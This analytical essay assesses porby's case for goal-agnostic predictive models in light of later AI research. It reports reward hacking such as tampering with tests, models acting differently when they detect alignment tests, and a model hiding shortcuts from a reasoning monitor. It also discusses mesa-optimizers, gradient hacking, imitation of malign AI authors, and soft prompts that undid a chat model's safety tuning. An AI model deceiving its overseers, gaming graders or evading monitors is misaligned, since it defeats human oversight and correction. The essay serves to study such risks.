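In the *FAQ*, porby gave a probability of about 70% that two claims are both true: some roughly goal-agnostic designs can provide strongly superhuman capability in a usable form, and industry will naturally tend toward such designs because they are more useful. Later events can partly test this forecast.

The leading companies have since put much more weight on reinforcement learning. In the newer method, a model writes out its reasoning or takes a series of actions, an automatic checker grades the outcome, for example by running tests on the code, and training reinforces whatever led to a good grade. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in predictive training. After one more tenfold increase for GPT-4.5,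 which OpenAI soon retired, the company shifted its emphasis to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a predictive model, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* still describes prediction as most of the process, but notes that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the computing for agents.

Porby's *FAQ* calls heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards an area of increased risk when training starts from a capable model, because such a model finds rewarded behavior much more often than an untrained one. He worried that the gains might tempt developers to go too far, but suspected that the method would become useless before it became dangerous. So far it has remained useful, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits it with dramatic improvements in mathematical reasoning and in agentic work such as software engineering. The part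 of his forecast about industry therefore looks wrong at present, at least if "roughly goal agnostic" excludes models with this much outcome-based training.

Porby might dispute that reading. In a LessWrong discussion about whether to avoid reinforcement learning, he argued that whether training is called reinforcement learning matters less than how much room it leaves for unintended solutions. A predictive model that has already learned a great deal reduces that room by guiding the search. He thought such training was unlikely to pose a threat as long as it stayed within reasonable bounds.

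Training still leaves some room for reward hacking, which means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. A coding agent, for example, may tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's o3 pointed out that safety training had reduced the model's reward hacking, but that o3 still did it in ordinary use. The participant added that some of the apparent improvement came from o3 learning to behave differently when it recognized an alignment test. OpenAI also observed elaborate "metagaming" in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The model's reasoning about its situation was so involved that researchers found it hard to tell whether it believed it was in a test.

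It is unclear whether such models seek reward everywhere or only when a task looks graded. In a 2026 LessWrong dispute, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant argued that a model seeking reward unconditionally would be much more annoying to use than current ones and would waste huge amounts of time on strategies that work only in training. Another replied that this gave too much weight to personal experience. The answer matters for porby's definition because seeking reward only in graded settings would be a conditional preference. But a coding agent's ordinary work looks much like a graded task, so its users could run into the behavior either way.

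Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) later proposed another predictor without agency, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories to explain observed data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts give explicit estimates of uncertainty. Porby gets useful work from a predictor by having it imitate capable characters, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a system that explains the world without imitating people or trying to please them. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough. This could be useful even if companies keep building agents.

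## How a predictor could acquire goals, and how to test for it

Conditioning and outside checks can make a predictor useful, but porby's argument that it is safe depends on the predictor staying close to his ideal. Training corrects a model only where there is a known answer to compare its output with. Most of the possible failures occur where there is no such answer, or where something inside the model gives the right answers because they serve a goal of its own.

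### Predictions that make themselves true

A reflective prediction is a prediction about something that the prediction itself will influence. As an illustration, suppose a bank's customers all read a trusted model's forecast of a run on the bank. If the model announces a 5% chance, they stay calm, and the real chance is 5%. If it announces 95%, most of them rush to withdraw their money, and the real chance is 95%. The expected loss is the same either way:

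−(0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95) ≈ 0.199 nats

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the loss doesn't favor either one. Even a slight leaning toward some goal in the model could then determine whether the bank fails.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse possibility, in which the model takes its own influence into account and picks the forecast that will turn out most accurate. Suppose that announcing either 50% or 1% would make that figure true. The expected loss is 0.693 nats at 50% and only 0.056 at 1%, so this model would announce 1%. That result is good for the bank, but the model would choose it because a calm bank is easy to predict. The same incentive could favor harmful outcomes, since dead people are also easier to predict than live ones, as Hubinger and colleagues point out.

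Ordinary training doesn't determine which kind of model emerges. The training text existed before the model did, so training included no cases where the model's prediction changed an outcome, and none where it should have changed the outcome but didn't.

Porby accepts in the *FAQ* that reflective predictions leave a model some freedom in principle, but argues that a prompt almost never leaves the answer completely open, because even a short one contains a lot of information about what should come next. Models given different prompts will tend to settle on different self-fulfilling answers, so he thinks a model would already need a strong bias toward harmful ones to choose them consistently. As a half-serious demonstration, he gave ChatGPT a prompt that called for a reflective prediction. In eight runs, it answered "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence"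 and "unity" once each. After a subtle change to the prompt, it always guessed correctly. The answers weren't arbitrary, but a word game with a tuned chat model is weak evidence about forecasts that move markets.

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby is less confident and lists questions that remain unanswered. One is whether developers could add trillions of artificial reflective predictions to the training data, all settling on a simple and harmless answer, and whether a model would then settle on such answers in new cases. Another is whether a model would still be useful enough if it were restricted to areas such as programming and proofs, where it wouldn't need to predict any predictors.

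Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model about a world in which nobody reads its answer. People would commit to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model what happens in that case. The researchers are generally pessimistic about this approach, partly because other AI systems might still predict what the model would have said and act on it.

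### Imitating a malign AI

A predictor could also write an AI's plans when nobody has asked it to imitate an AI. When a user asks for an impressive document, the model has to infer who would have written it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to inferring who played a very strong game of chess. The players were probably exceptional humans if the game is from 1990, but at least one was almost certainly a computer if it is from 2022. Similarly, a model asked for a full solution to AI alignment, dated one year from now, might infer that a malign superintelligence wrote it to manipulate its readers.

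Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI exists and would produce the requested document, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would produce it themselves. Given that the document exists, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001), or 91%. For a more ordinary paper, which people had a 1 in 10 chance of writing, the figure is about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why harder requests carry more risk. Even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, its best guess at a manipulative document could still do harm.

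Developers could try to rule out an AI author with a prompt that describes a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a powerful AI could have faked the evidence of the disaster, so the prompt can't push the chance of an AI author below the model's estimate of the chance that such an AI already exists. Developers could instead train only on older text, but this would deprive the model of a lot of useful data. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what any conceivable group of humans could do.

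The predictor can remain goal agnostic throughout, because the malign aims belong to the author it imitates. Porby generally replies to worries about dangerous characters by saying that they are extremely rare among all the things a broad predictor might write, so people can avoid asking for them. That reply is weaker here, because the user asked for something good and the difficulty of the request made a dangerous author likely. This is a serious problem for a proposal that aims at strongly superhuman capability.

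### An optimizer inside the predictor

Porby thinks strong predictors will almost inevitably learn some internal form of search or optimization, because it helps them predict. Researchers call an optimizer that arises inside a model during training a mesa-optimizer. It would be dangerous if it had aims of its own and knew to hide them. The *FAQ* gives the most probable route porby could think of:

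1. Training finds that an extremely good way to predict is to build a general optimizer, one that would be trivially easy to point at a different target.
2. Further training strengthens this optimizer, and a large share of the model's predictions come to depend on it.
3. It becomes capable of recognizing that it is in training, but doesn't yet use that ability.
4. Something switches its target to another goal, and it goes on predicting well in training only because that serves the new goal. The switch happens too quickly for gradient descent to push back.

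He strongly doubts three parts of this story. Training may not favor an optimizer that is so easy to redirect. The switch probably wouldn't be fast enough to escape correction. And the optimizer's task becomes harder after the switch, because it must pursue its goal and still predict every kind of text as well as before. If its predictions get worse anywhere in the training data, gradient descent has an error to correct.

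A goal that developed slowly would bias the model's predictions long before the model could hide it, and the loss penalizes such bias. If a goal appeared suddenly, the model would have to gain at the same time the ability to hide it and to influence its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Porby thinks training is very unlikely to produce this combination, but adds that being wrong about it would be important.

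These replies concern inputs that training covers. porby expects a predictor's output on inputs far from the training data to decay into noise, with a few "islands" where it behaves like some kind of agent. He sees no reason for the islands to share a goal unless a single hidden optimizer controls them all, so this worry is largely the same as the previous one.

A little informal evidence supports porby's view. In private experiments with toy models, he and another researcher both found that a model lost its ability at one task almost immediately once they switched its training to a related task. This suggests that training tends to erase whatever it doesn't reinforce. Porby wanted a much larger test, in which researchers would plant a hidden behavior in a model and check whether the behavior survived another trillion tokens of broad, ordinary training.

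### Online training and more room to compute

Porby's argument assumes offline training, which uses a fixed collection of text. In online training, the model's own outputs affect what it trains on next. A strange passage the model wrote could then become the only example of its kind in the data. This makes training unstable at best, and at worst creates a weakness an adversary can exploit. Developers might still turn to online training if they can't collect enough fixed data.

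The model's design could also matter. A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, which leaves little room for anything that doesn't help with prediction. Universal transformers can repeat their internal steps as often as a problem requires, which allows and encourages richer forms of internal optimization. The *FAQ* gives an absurdly extreme example of a model that contains a whole simulated world, where a hero spends years on a quest to find each next-token prediction. A mad wizard in that world might work out what his reality is for and start to interfere. Porby argues that a predictive loss alone doesn't guarantee a goalless model if there is enough unconstrained space between the input and the output. He hopes that tightly constrained designs will win out because they are easier to train and more efficient.

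Porby proposed comparing designs directly. The simplest would be a network that takes in a window of text and predicts one token, with no way to make that prediction less accurate in order to improve a later one. Researchers could also use reinforcement learning to make a model strongly goal-directed, then switch its training to pure prediction and watch how quickly the goal-directed behavior fades.

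### Three ways to look for a hidden goal

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* outlines three kinds of test for model-level instrumental behavior.

In the simplest test, researchers cut many existing texts in half and have the model write new second halves. They score the originals and the new versions with many reward functions, each representing a goal the model might have. If White wins 50% of 1,000 recorded chess games but 58% of the regenerated ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The model might favor White, or it might just be worse at predicting how people play Black. Nobody can test every possible reward function, so the method would miss an unexpected goal. Porby thought some goals were much more likely than others, and the most obvious one to check for is steering text toward passages that are easy to predict.

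The second kind of test uses the model's probabilities directly, so it requires generating less text. Researchers would compare these probabilities with the true ones and check whether the errors lean toward actions that serve a given goal. They could identify those actions with a Q network, a model from reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The true probabilities are unknown for most text, but researchers studying a fine-tuned model can instead compare it with its base model, which was trained only on prediction. This comparison can show what the tuning added, but it can't reveal any goal that the base model already had.

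For the third, researchers would prompt predictors to act out known goals, record the resulting probabilities, and train another network to recognize the goals from them. This detector would miss goals unlike those in its training data. Porby suggested training it on a very wide range of goals, so that it might learn to detect the presence of a goal without identifying it. Even then, its training examples would come from goals that predictors were prompted to act out, and a model's own bias might look different.

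A sufficiently capable model that was hiding its goals could also behave well on every input the researchers tried. Porby acknowledged that his first test assumes the model isn't already strongly adversarial.

### Why a predictor might be easier to inspect

Tests of outputs matter less if researchers can read a model's internal activity. Unlike a scheming model, a goal-agnostic model has no reason to make that activity hard to read. The *FAQ* presents this as the clearest benefit of goal agnosticism itself, as opposed to the general abilities of predictors.

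Developers can lose this advantage by training a model on the readings of the tools they use to inspect it. A truth probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is being truthful. Porby imagines one language model trained to predict text and also rewarded for high scores on such a probe, and a second trained only to predict the first one's outputs. Even if both end up writing the same text, porby expects the first model to score higher on the probe and the second to give more trustworthy readings. This is because the reward encouraged the first model to change its internal activity to raise its score, while the second was trained only on the text. Porby therefore asks developers not to reward models for their probe readings.

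Google reported a related effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is indirect support for porby's warning that a model can learn to satisfy a monitor without changing the behavior the monitor is meant to catch. The result concerns written reasoning in a model trained by reinforcement, not internal activity in a pure predictor, and it doesn't show that a pure predictor would be easy to read.

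### Measuring how close a behavior is

Porby does not appear to have published the tests he promised in 2023, at least not in the form he described. His published experiments, in Nordby's paper on soft prompts, instead address how easily someone could push a goal-agnostic model into dangerous behavior, even by accident.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. An ordinary prompt can use only the embeddings that belong to real tokens. A soft prompt consists of embeddings that can take any values, so gradient descent can adjust them gradually. The method has three steps:

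1. Insert some number of these soft tokens into the model's input.
2. Run the model and calculate its loss on the behavior the researcher wants.
3. Adjust the soft tokens to lower the loss, leaving the model itself unchanged, and repeat.

Nordby defines the conditional distance to a behavior as the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold. If no threshold is obvious, the researcher looks for saturation, the point at which adding another token no longer lowers the loss meaningfully. The model easily falls into a behavior that takes one soft token, while a behavior that takes hundreds is unlikely to appear by chance.

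Most of the experiments used small Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The losses below (lower is better) are for the largest model tested on each task and for both versions of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

| Task and model | No soft tokens | 1 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text like the training data (410 million) | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating a nine-token phrase (410 million) | 15.46 | 2.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
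| Predicting eight tokens further ahead than usual (410 million) | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Finding a path on an 8-by-8 board (410 million) | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess games (160 million) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predicting web text (TinyLlama before chat tuning) | 2.3097 | 2.3423 | 2.2863 | 2.2848 |
| Predicting web text (TinyLlama after chat tuning) | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |

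The first row comes closest to a test for hidden goals. A goal that affected a model's predictions would make them worse somewhere, so if a soft prompt had greatly improved them, the model might have been predicting less well than it could. Nordby found no improvement on this kind of text at any model size. That is mildly reassuring, but a bias limited to a few unusual inputs would barely change the average, and few people would expect models this small to conceal anything.

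Repeating a single token took the fewest soft tokens, with four bringing the loss almost to zero in every model. Pathfinding took more. With 64 soft tokens, the 410-million-parameter model solved one board perfectly, including the two wasted and two invalid moves that Nordby had asked for, but on another board it wrongly output that no path existed. Chess took the most. The 160-million-parameter model was still improving at 1,024 soft tokens, where its loss was 0.910, and the 70-million-parameter model leveled off around 512. Even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models may have no real chess ability to draw out, and that the long prompts were assembling it from unrelated pieces.

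The chat experiment has the clearest consequences for safety. Chat tuning had made TinyLlama slightly worse at predicting web text, and Nordby trained a soft prompt to reverse this. The loss fell from 2.3342 to 2.2958 with 16 soft tokens and to 2.2935 with 64, both below the untuned model's initial loss of 2.3097. Some of that gain came from adapting to a new collection of text, because soft prompts helped the untuned model too. When both models had 64 soft tokens, the gap between them shrank by about two-thirds, from 0.0245 to 0.0087.

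The assistant's character changed as well. Given a malicious instruction and a question meant to stir up controversy about a company, the original chat model ignored both and listed General Electric's strengths. With the soft prompt, it wrote sarcastically about Goldman Sachs's executives. It still tended to write dialogues, so some of the tuning remained. But the short soft prompt had undone much of it without changing the model itself or using examples chosen to make the assistant misbehave.

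Soft prompt results depend on training settings, which may need to change with the task and the length of the prompt, and a model may not be able to attend well to a very long prompt. Nordby ran everything on a single graphics card and had to stop most experiments before they converged. That may be why 64 soft tokens did worse than 16 at pathfinding. Failing to find a soft prompt also doesn't prove that no input could produce a behavior. Even when a soft prompt does produce it, a person typing ordinary words might not be able to.

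### Later evidence from language models

Research on emergent misalignment has since suggested that some bad behavior is easy to bring out in a model. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In a related proof of concept, *Emergent Instrumental Reasoning Without Explicit Goals*, models received 10 to 20 examples of code whose flaws had no clear motive. The models then seemed to adopt goals that could explain the flaws, such as sabotaging competitors or taking over the world, and acted on those goals in coding and other tasks.

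This partly fits porby's picture. A predictor given a series of suspicious flaws should infer an author with a reason for them, and that author's goals would be trajectory-level. But it also shows that a little input may be enough to produce a harmful character that nobody described. If developers trained a model on such examples, the character could become part of the model and no longer depend on the prompt.

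*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested AI agents in realistic settings that gave them little encouragement to misbehave. Most of the models showed instrumental behavior rarely but systematically. This doesn't refute porby's claim about pure predictors, because he expects agents built on predictors to have goals, and many current models have also had extensive reinforcement learning. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare such agents with their base models and separate the bias in the model from the aims of the character it is playing.

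*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) found that more capable models were not necessarily harder to steer away from such behavior. This is encouraging for porby's plan to control a strong predictor through its input, but steerability is also a risk when developers publish a model's weights. Developers want the model to respond reliably when they tell it to stop or refuse, but an attacker benefits if it responds just as reliably to harmful instructions. Anyone with the weights can also train a soft prompt like the one that changed TinyLlama.
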